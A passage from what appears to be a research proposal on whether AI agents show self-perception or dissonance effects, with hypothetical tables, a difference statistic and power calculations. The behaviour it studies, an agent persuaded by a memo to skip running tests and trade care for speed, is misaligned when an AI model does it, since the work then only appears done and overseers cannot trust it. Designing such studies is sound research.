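|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Free | No | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| Reader | Free | Yes | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Reader | Required | No | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Reader | Required | Yes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
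| Other model | Free | No | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Other model | Free | Yes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Other model | Required | No | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Other model | Required | Yes | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the shift is only a context effect, the writer's name makes no difference. The memo moves the agent from 10% to 35%, and the log moves it part of the way back because it records careful work. Freely choosing to write the memo might make it more persuasive, since readers tend to trust volunteers, but the effect should be the same under both names.

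Self-perception and dissonance both predict that a free choice matters more when the reader wrote the memo. One can measure this by subtracting the effect of choice on another model's memo from its effect on the reader's own:

*D* = (own, free − own, required) − (other's, free − other's, required)

Without the log, *D* is 0 points for the context effect, 15 for self-perception and 10 for dissonance-like change.

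The log distinguishes between the last two explanations, as reminding people of their earlier opinion was meant to. If the agent infers its values from its conduct, nine careful jobs count as evidence against the memo, so *D* falls, here from 15 to 10. Under dissonance theory, those jobs make the contradiction with a memo it chose to write more obvious, so the agent moves further towards the memo and *D* rises from 10 to 35. Greenwald's warning about "crucial" tests still applies, and a rise in *D* would not show that the agent felt any discomfort.

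If the agent's ratings changed but its test-running didn't, the memo would have changed the agent's stated values but not the values it acts on. If its ratings of AI agents in general changed as much as its ratings of itself, the memo would have changed its opinion of speed but not its view of itself. A second job, such as checking a report that contains a wrong total, would show whether the change spread to work the memo didn't mention.

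With 150 runs per cell and skip rates of about a third, the 95% margin of error on *D* is about 15 points for either half of the design, and about 11 when the cells with and without the log are combined. The experiment could barely detect the self-perception pattern in the table. The margin for the change in *D* when the log is added is about 21 points, so the experiment could detect the 25-point rise under dissonance but not the 5-point fall under self-perception. Even with all 1,200 runs, an authorship effect as small as the 5 points found for GPT-5.4's moral ratings would be at the limit of what the experiment could detect. Halving the margins would take 4,800 runs, which is far easier with models than with students.

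The researchers should then repeat the whole experiment with a sentence added to every prompt saying that this is a study of cognitive dissonance. If *D* rose with the log only in that version, the most likely explanation would be that the models had learned the theory and were reproducing the result it predicts.
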